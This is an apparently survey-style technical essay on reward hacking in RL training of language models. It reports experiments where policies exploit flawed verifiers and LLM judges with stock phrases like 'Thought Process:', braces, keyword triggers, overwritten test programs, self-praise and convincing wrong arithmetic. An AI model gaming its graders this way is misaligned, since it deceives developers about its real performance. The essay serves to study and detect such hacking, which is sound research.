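Some policies tolerate a lot of reward noise. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

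More computation does not always make up for noisy rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added controlled noise to the rewards of two small Qwen models on GSM8K and varied the number of answers sampled per prompt. The runs with noisy rewards stayed behind those with clean rewards, even with substantially more answers per prompt.

Part of this is consistent with the theory once it includes the drift penalty, because Rad and colleagues' equations then no longer lead to p = 0. Instead, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, which is closer to its starting point when J is lower. More training then can't make up for a noisy judge. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain one study with a drift penalty and a fixed training budget, in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study also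 left out GRPO's clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

The oddest departure is at J = 0, where rewards are random and carry no information about correctness. Random rewards still raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The explanation is disputed. Clipping may amplify a habit of code-style reasoning that the Qwen model already had. The model may also have seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. Under either explanation, a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

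The more serious limitation of J for language-model judges is that it assumes fixed error rates. If a policy learns to include a phrase that the judge always accepts in every answer, the false-positive rate on its answers rises to 100% and J falls to zero or below.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by adding them to a perfect verifier one at a time. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and measured pass@1, the share of new sums each model solved in a single attempt.

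| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
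| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while one that accepted a single keyword lowered it by 85. The general pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

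The two keywords had different effects because the policy learned a different way of answering with each one. It opened answers with "Certainly" and then mostly solved the sum properly, but its accuracy stopped improving because correct and incorrect answers now earned the same reward. With "python", it wrote something that looked like Python code and made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −033.054.

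Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. It is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage computed from true correctness. The value is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. The researchers then repeated the experiment on OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases, one training run for each. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

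| Phrase that the verifier always accepts | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrase "Let me verify" did no visible harm. The policy initially used it in about one answer in 17, but those answers were less accurate than average, and the phrase disappeared before the policy could exploit it. Answers containing "Reason step by" were about as inaccurate but twice as common, and that phrase came to dominate. The policy ended up repeatedly copying its instructions instead of answering.

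It seems better to treat the initial frequency and the conditional advantage as separate factors in these results. The initial frequency largely determines whether a harmful trigger gets established, and the conditional advantage determines whether an established trigger leads to a plateau or a collapse. Gupta and Joshi instead say that the damage follows the product of the two, but the four phrases don't fit a simple product. Those with a positive product led to a plateau, the one with a slightly negative product was harmless, and the one with the most negative product led to collapse.

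A trigger also has to work reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word at all, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a perfect verifier. A plausible reason is that solving the sums soon earned more reward than a trick that works half the time. If so, the same trick would be more dangerous on problems that the policy can rarely solve.

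A verifier with a lower initial error rate can still produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side with versions that accepted them only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. The one-sided versions made fewer errors at the start but produced worse policies, probably because they rewarded the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

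Systematic false negatives are usually milder, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In the most extreme version, the judge rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay.

Even the "rare" three-word phrases in the experiments appeared in at least 5% of the policy's answers before training. An answer that consists only of a colon, which can fool real judges, is presumably much rarer, so the experiments leave a gap for such errors. The closest evidence is a run in which an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and so learned as if the verifier were perfect.

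### How soon a policy finds a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with language-model judges on open-ended tasks. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a particular feature. The policy receives only the sum, but the researchers can track the rubric score separately and see when it diverges from the total.

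The researchers tested four features: certain words, phrases that wish the reader well, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, for a total of eight runs. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The *onset* of reward hacking is the first step at which the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the average reward and a noticeable share of the top-scoring answers contain the feature. Because "noticeable" is arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

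The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never exploited the well-wishing phrases on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare on those tasks and that the policy might have found them with longer training.

Features that appeared more often in answers that were good anyway tended to be discovered earlier. The researchers measured how strongly each feature was associated with success over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, using an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

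| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Well-wishing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. This is probably because training reinforces a feature of good answers along with them from the start, so the policy uses it more and collects the bonus more often, while lower rubric scores work against a feature of bad answers. Three runs per dataset is thin evidence, but the result agrees with what Egashira and colleagues found for phrases with a positive conditional advantage. The order of onset also stayed the same when Wang and colleagues varied the bonus between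 0.3 and 1.0.

The self-praise run started hacking last but ended with a lower HealthBench score than the well-wishing run, which started first. The policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, compared with 36.1 after the self-praise run and 43.2 after the well-wishing run. Self-praise also did the most harm on the instruction-following test.

The late onsets are also a reason to be cautious about triggers that look harmless in short experiments. Egashira and colleagues stopped their three-word runs after 300 steps at most, and three of the six onsets in CHERRL came after step 300. The tasks and training settings differ, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but "let me verify" might have come back in a longer run.

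After hacking began, the rewarded feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. The three-part format on VerInstruct was the exception, probably because the policy was less able to produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded every time with the words, 98.7% of the time with the well-wishing phrases and 95.0% with self-praise, but only 66.0% with the format. The format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

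Egashira and colleagues saw something similar with a verifier that accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range. The policy had trouble producing answers within most ranges, and the false-positive rate generally stayed below 30%. It did better when the range was close to its usual answer length. A more capable policy would presumably find both the format and the length easier to produce, so a larger policy may be able to exploit a bias that a small one can't.

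CHERRL's bias is artificial: its bonus is a constant 0.5 for a feature that the second judge was told to look for, while an ordinary judge has many smaller and less consistent biases. Unmodified judges have also caused collapses, but in CHERRL the onset of exploitation is known, so the researchers could test an automatic detector against it.

### Errors that work on many prompts

The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an update that makes a phrase more likely on one prompt usually changes its probability on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how this affects a verifier's false positives in *Wrong the Same Way*.

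They start from a case in which training would not change the mix of right and wrong among accepted answers at all. If training maximizes the reward r minus a drift penalty with weight β, and finds the exact optimum, the new policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where π_ref is the original policy. Every accepted answer to a prompt gets multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of wrong to right among them stays what it was. This is bad enough on hard prompts. If the original policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the judge accepts 4% of the time, then with a small penalty the trained policy will be wrong about 80% of the time. But the policy would have inherited that ratio from the original model, and training would not have made it worse.

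Actual training takes many small steps on shared weights, which can change the ratio. Suppose the judge accepts a certain wrong answer on some prompts and rejects it on others. The answer gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely where the judge accepts it. It gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely where the judge rejects it and accepts something else. Because the weights are shared, each update also affects the other prompts. Training therefore makes an error more likely if the judge accepts it on almost every prompt, and less likely if the judge accepts it on only one.

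Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny transformer of about 100,000 parameters and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. This setup was small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one specific wrong number. In some runs each problem had its own wrong number, and in others groups of problems, in some cases all 64, shared one. The verifier's false-positive rate was the same in every run.

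Before training, about 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong number, but rose to 16.0% when all 64 problems shared the same one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The 16.0% is an average over ten runs, which ended between 2% and 56%. The difference was much larger with GRPO and groups of eight, where the share of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong number and rose by 66 when they shared one.

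To check that shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. The share of wrong answers then no longer depended on how many problems had the same wrong number.

Their analysis also suggests a rough threshold, under simplifying assumptions: training amplifies a wrong answer if the share of its probability that lies on prompts where the judge accepts it is larger than the judge's current overall acceptance rate. That rate is low early in training and when the problems are hard, so an error can become more common at first and less common later. Li and colleagues caution that the threshold reflects only one of several influences of similar size, and the learning rate alone could reverse the outcome for errors that the judge accepts on few problems.

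Fixing an error that recurs on every problem can improve accuracy more than fixing the same number of scattered errors, so it matters which errors are fixed first. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues used a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every problem and other wrong answers that differed from problem to problem. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the universal one led to a true accuracy of 98.7%, and removing the scattered ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The training reward was at least 97.3% in all of these runs, so no one could have identified the better repair from the error count or the reward curve.

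If the effect carries over to large models, accepting empty answers and stock phrases is about the worst error a language-model judge can make. The model being trained can answer any question with "Thought process:", while a wrong number that the judge accepts on one problem is useless on the next.

There is some indirect support for this in larger models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming problems with incomplete tests, where each test suite accepted different wrong programs. These gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that such gaps are too problem-specific to spread, whereas editing the test file, a trick that other policies have learned, works on every problem. They have not measured this on a real language model.

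## Training runs in which mathematics and reasoning judges were exploited

In the experiments above, the researchers planted the errors. In other training runs, policies found unintended errors, sometimes in graders that had looked accurate when tested.

### Answers that shrank to an opening phrase

The most extreme case is the run that led Zhao and colleagues to test judges with empty answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was ten times larger and had the reference answer. The run made one pass over 30,000 questions gathered from the web, with four answers to each, in about 234 batches of 128 questions.

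During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and its divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Most of the rest were variants of the second phrase. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

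That 90% probably explains why the collapse was so complete. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to solve nine in ten such questions, so the phrase earned more reward than honest attempts did. The phrase was also easy to find, because many solutions begin with a similar opening and the judge read the whole response, so the policy only had to stop after the opening.

"Thought Process:" was probably not the phrase that would have earned the most reward. In the later tests, the same judge accepted "Solution" more often than "Thought Process:" on four of the five datasets, though sometimes only slightly. The policy seems to have settled on a phrase that it already tended to write and that worked well enough, which is consistent with the experiments with planted keywords.

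A drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older method that may have made the collapse worse because it does not compare the answers to one prompt with each other. Under GRPO, a prompt stops reinforcing a successful trick once all its answers use it, but plain REINFORCE can go on reinforcing the trick.

Training runs with the same set-up can end differently. Gupta and Joshi report that with another judge, which gave only binary verdicts, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

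### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues ran into the problem while trying to make the small model in their hybrid grader recognize more of the correct answers that the rules missed. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B judge answers to 1,000 problems, kept the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

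They then used the original and the fine-tuned model in separate GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o regraded answers to 1,000 training questions to estimate the true reward. With the original model, the training reward stayed close to this estimate. With the fine-tuned model, the training reward surged around step 450, the estimate later fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed.

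The fine-tuned verifier failed on two other training sets as well, and sooner:

| Training set | Rewards diverge near step | Benchmark | Score with rules only | Score with the fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 450 | Six mathematics tests | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 400 | Six mathematics tests | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 200 | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 35.9 |

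The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out the later collapse. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the policy scored slightly below the 36.4 it had scored before training.

The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with a long string of random characters. In one example, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy answered "{". In its reasoning, the verifier used the reference answer to complete this as the set {0.3}, treated a set containing one number as equivalent to that number, and accepted the answer. In another example, the verifier copied out a line of gibberish and judged it equal to 2039191.

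This differs from Zhao and colleagues' explanation for large judges, which is that the judges compare the reference with their own solution. Huang and colleagues' verifier received only the final answer extracted from each response, so a solution's opening phrase would not have reached it. This helps explain why the two policies learned different tricks.

It is less clear why only the fine-tuned verifier was exploited during training. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with 13 kinds of trick answer on 471 problems. Symbols such as "{" fooled the original model 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%, which is not a large difference. The researchers suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original model, but the same policy easily produced a brace in the run with the fine-tuned verifier.

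The prompts may be part of the reason. Unlike the fine-tuned model's prompt, the original model's prompt left out the question and told the model to reject nonsense. That can't be the whole explanation either, because General-Verifier also received the question, and a hybrid containing it raised the Skywork-OR1 score to 60.6 without signs of hacking. This happened even though gibberish fooled General-Verifier more often in the tests than it fooled the fine-tuned model (18.1% against 10.6%).

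The tests are therefore a poor guide to which verifier a policy will exploit. The 77.9% success rate against generative verifiers also comes from just one trick against one verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted answers at that rate when they merely claimed to be correct and gave a vague reason. Its average across all 13 tricks was 23.7%.

Only 0.4% of the tricks fooled xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues used it in another run on DeepScaleR. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate through step 550, about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed. This agreement alone does not rule out hacking, because GPT-4o also accepts some empty answers. But the policy's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9 at step 50 to 21.7 at step 550, and it could not have improved that score by answering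 with braces.

Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a trick answer more chances to influence the verdict. The brace example supports this, since the verifier's own reasoning led it to accept the answer. However, xVerify-3B is also twice as large as the fine-tuned verifier and was trained on different data, so this run doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

### Process reward models as the only reward

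The simplest way to turn a process reward model's step scores into a single reward is to multiply them. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) compared this reward with one from a rule-based checker. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct policies of two sizes, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score the steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each policy solved.

| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
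|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Rule-based checker | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 | 15.29 |
| 1.5B | Product of step scores | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 | 5.04 |
| 7B | Rule-based checker | 92.33 | 61.67 | 42.17 | 30.67 |
| 7B | Product of step scores | 92.00 | 61.00 | 40.96 | 30.67 |

The figures 71.11 and 31.16 belong to separately trained policies, although the difference between them is sometimes described as a fall. Evidence of hacking within a run comes from a set of hard training problems, on which the product of the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat.

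Agrawal and colleagues also rescored the policy's answers with Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that was not used in training. The answers averaged 0.508 from the training grader and 0.033 from Math-Shepherd. A policy trained with their method, which uses a process reward model only when the rule-based checker rejects every answer to a prompt, averaged 0.201 from the training grader and 0.142 from Math-Shepherd. Both policies got less than 2% of the answers right, so the first policy's much higher score from the training grader came more from matching what that grader rewards than from better mathematics.

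This kind of hacking is harder to spot than a collapse to "Thought Process:". Given a problem about circles and squares nested inside each other, the policy wrote a long solution in numbered steps that began by restating the problem. The individual steps looked plausible and scored well, but the final answer was wrong. A chart of response length would have revealed the collapse that Zhao and colleagues described, but it could easily have looked normal here.

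Much of the damage came from multiplying the step scores together. One low score can sharply reduce the product, so multiplication may reward a policy for writing safe steps that do little to solve the problem. In another run, the same process reward model again supplied all the reward, but each step's advantage depended on how its score and those of later steps compared with the rest of the group. The 1.5B policy in that run reached 67.7 on GSM8K.

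When Math-Shepherd supplied the step scores for the product, the policy scored 36.2 on MATH-500, compared with 14.2 when the Qwen grader supplied them. Agrawal and colleagues consider Math-Shepherd the weaker grader, so this is another case in which the apparently better grader produced a worse policy.

It is unclear why the 7B policy was almost unaffected. Before training, it failed all its attempts on 41.7% of MATH problems, close to the smaller policy's 45.6%, so it also had many problems on which a trick could have raised its reward. Its greater ability to earn rewards with correct solutions therefore seems insufficient to explain the difference.

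Tiwari and colleagues' run, in which rewording the answers removed 43% of the score gain, also used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a process reward model as the only reward. The two studies used different graders, so the problem is less likely to be peculiar to one grader.

### Runs in which errors did little harm

Other experiments have led researchers to worry much less about verifier errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained policies on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the unit test results. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share that a program passed. They always evaluated the trained policy with the uncorrupted tests.

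In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes inverted every test result for every answer to a prompt, choosing the affected prompts afresh each time. Without this noise, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.890 over two late checkpoints. Its average stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of the groups of answers inverted, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough because the validation set had only 90 problems. The 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

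The algebra shows why this noise is so mild. If every reward r in a group becomes 1 − r, the group's average changes to match and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A.$$

With 20% of the groups inverted, the average signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of its original strength. The factor 1 − 2p is the J of the previous section when both error rates equal p. Clipping makes the actual updates more complicated.

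Inverting the results of individual answers is more harmful than inverting those of whole groups at the same rate. If all eight answers to a hard prompt fail every test, inverting the whole group gives every answer a reward of 1, so all the advantages are still zero. Inverting only one result gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 for a program that doesn't work.

Plesner and colleagues compared several kinds of noise at a rate of 10%, and also replaced the tests with language-model judges. A judge read the program and the tests and predicted which tests would pass, without running anything. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.487 before training:

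| Source of the training reward | Best score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests without errors | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Whole groups inverted | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Whole answers inverted | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Individual test results inverted | 0.854 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The policy did nearly as well with the 30-billion-parameter judge as with real tests. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's performance peaked at step 39 and then got worse while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results in their own runs, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones.

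The policy trained with the small judge probably exploited it, because the judge's reward rose while the policy's score fell, although Plesner and colleagues did not identify a particular trick. The falling score alone would not show exploitation. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.658 to 0.505 even though it trained on error-free tests.

They also tried the whole-group noise on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.600 with correct rewards and 0.603 with 30% of the groups inverted. Each setting was run once, with a different training algorithm, but the result gives some reason to think the tolerance isn't limited to code.

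### Why the results differ

The title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* describes the results with random noise better than those with the small judge. A policy can't trigger a random inversion, but the one that wrote "Thought Process:" could trigger its judge's mistake on demand. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled noise does not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

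The same distinction helps explain why the other experiments had mild results. In the study by Lv and colleagues, whether a reward was flipped depended on the question, so again no phrase could trigger a flip. The incomplete programming tests described earlier each accepted different wrong programs.

Reward errors can lower accuracy even when a policy can't trigger them with a general trick. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced reference answers with wrong answers produced by the model. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors are presumably easy to learn because the model already tends to make them, but each wrong answer is useful on only one question, so the policy can't reuse it across questions as it could an opening phrase.

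Checkers that are ordinary programs can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with logic puzzles in which the policy was supposed to find a general rule behind a set of examples. The checker was a program that tested only whether the resulting labels were right, and some policies learned to list the labels without finding a rule. Training reward and true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 on a scale of 10.

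An exploitable error doesn't guarantee that a policy will exploit it. No hacking appeared in the runs with the original 1.5-billion-parameter judge or General-Verifier, though those runs may have ended too soon.

Verifier noise that seems harmless on the training task can still lower performance on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which Llama-3.2-3B scored 43.9 instead of 73.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when verifier errors were left uncorrected. Plesner and colleagues evaluated each policy on the kind of problem it had trained on, so their results can't rule out such a loss.

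### Few runs and similar models

Most of these findings rest on very few runs. Plesner and colleagues trained one policy with each judge, and Huang and colleagues report one run for each combination of verifier and dataset. If half of the runs with a judge collapse, as happened with the binary judge on MATH, a single run has an even chance of avoiding collapse, and three runs have a one-in-eight chance of all avoiding it. The successful run with xVerify-3B is encouraging, but it can't show that collapse is rare with that verifier.

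The models are also very similar. In the runs by Zhao, Huang, Agrawal and Plesner in which the policy probably or certainly exploited its grader, the policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the grader was a Qwen model or built on one. A Qwen judge may be unusually tolerant of phrases that a Qwen policy tends to write, but none of these runs included a comparison that could test this. The wider literature does not help much, because almost all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also used Qwen policies, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

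Whether a policy learns to cheat may depend on its model family. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies could cheat by overwriting the program that tested them. The researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained this trick. During reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

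It is also hard to predict what much larger policies would do. A stronger policy can produce more elaborate tricks, but it can also solve more problems and so has less to gain from tricks. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment the larger policy was safer, but they compared only two sizes, and the larger had just 7 billion parameters.

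## Judges without a reference answer and the reward for plausible mistakes

Most of the mathematics judges described so far could compare an answer with the correct one. A judge without a reference can solve the problem itself and compare results, or it can read the answer and look for mistakes. A judge that only reads the answer often catches contradictions and arithmetic errors, but it accepts wrong answers with no visible flaw. Its verdict then measures how plausible the answer looks, which is only loosely related to whether it is correct.

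A judge may grade an answer by how plausible it looks, even when the judge could solve the problem itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to basic math questions that it could answer correctly on its own.

How many mistakes a judge misses also depends on which model wrote the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without a reference. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models' solutions more often contained contradictions or other obvious errors, while a stronger model's mistake tended to appear in an otherwise coherent solution. The stronger model's mistakes were convincing even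 though no one had trained it against the judge.

### A policy trained on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by a different Zhou (2026), examined what happens when training rewards such verdicts. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was both policy and judge. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions. The judge saw the question, the final answer and the reasoning, and gave a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.

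The training method was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here each pair consisted of an answer the judge had accepted and one it had rejected. DPO doesn't use group averages as GRPO does, but both methods reinforce whatever the judge prefers.

Zhou wanted a policy that made many mistakes on an easy task, so he had it answer in a compact format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy at about 21%. A hidden check measured the true reward by comparing final answers with the correct ones. The result was never used in training or given to the policy or the judge.

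On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not change significantly.

After training, the policy made about as many mistakes as before, but they were more convincing. On a smaller set of 128 test questions, the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. For an 8-billion-parameter policy and judge, the figure rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers accepted after training were tidy solutions with bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those accepted before, so length does not explain the increase.

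A control run used the same data and algorithm but took its preferences from the exact-match check. In that run, the judge's pass rate changed by about as much as accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO alone.

### How large the gap can become

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy follows from the judge's two error rates. As before, c is the policy's accuracy, and f₊ and f₋ are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The pass rate is

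$$p=c(1-f_-)+(1-c)f_+.$$

Subtracting the accuracy c gives

$$p-c=(1-c)f_+-c\,f_-.$$

After training, accuracy was about 0.20, the false-positive rate was 0.91 and the false-negative rate was 0.035, so the gap was 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72. Zhou's average gap over three runs was slightly larger, at 0.735, because these error rates come from the run with the mildest hacking.

The same formula gives a gap of 0.51 before training, when the false-positive rate was 0.65. Training added about 0.23, so more than two thirds of the final gap was there from the start. A developer who had checked the judge's verdicts against correct answers before training would have seen a serious problem.

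A false-positive rate can't exceed 1, and false negatives only reduce the gap, so

$$p-c\le 1-c.$$

This ceiling follows from arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. Zhou also uses a version based on the policy's accuracy before training. That version assumes that training doesn't make the policy less accurate, so experiments could disprove it. The assumption held here, but it would fail in a run like the one that collapsed onto "Thought Process:".

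| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Measured gap | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K without reasoning | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K without reasoning | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic with reasoning | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

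With reasoning on, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but only about one answer in six was wrong. Accurate policies are less exposed mainly because they make fewer mistakes for the judge to accept. The gap was negative on TruthfulQA because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

A strict judge also helps. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as both policy and judge, initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and its pass rate stayed closer to its accuracy during training. Zhou therefore uses the first term of the gap formula, the initial false-positive rate times the share of wrong answers, as a rough risk score. The score's ranking of the settings matched how badly each was hacked.

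*Variation in Verification* suggests that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, so higher accuracy may offer less protection. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer. If a weak policy is right 40% of the time and the judge accepts 32% of its mistakes, the share of answers accepted exceeds the share that are correct by 0.60 × 0.32 ≈ 0.19. If a stronger policy is right 75% of the time but the judge accepts 83% of its mistakes, the gap is 0.25 × 0.83 ≈ 0.21. The accuracies are invented, but the acceptance rates match those of Qwen2.5-72B when it judged the weaker and stronger model.

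### Other judges and a panel of three

A policy trained on its own verdicts might have learned only the quirks of one model. Zhou checked this by giving the policy's answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
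| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

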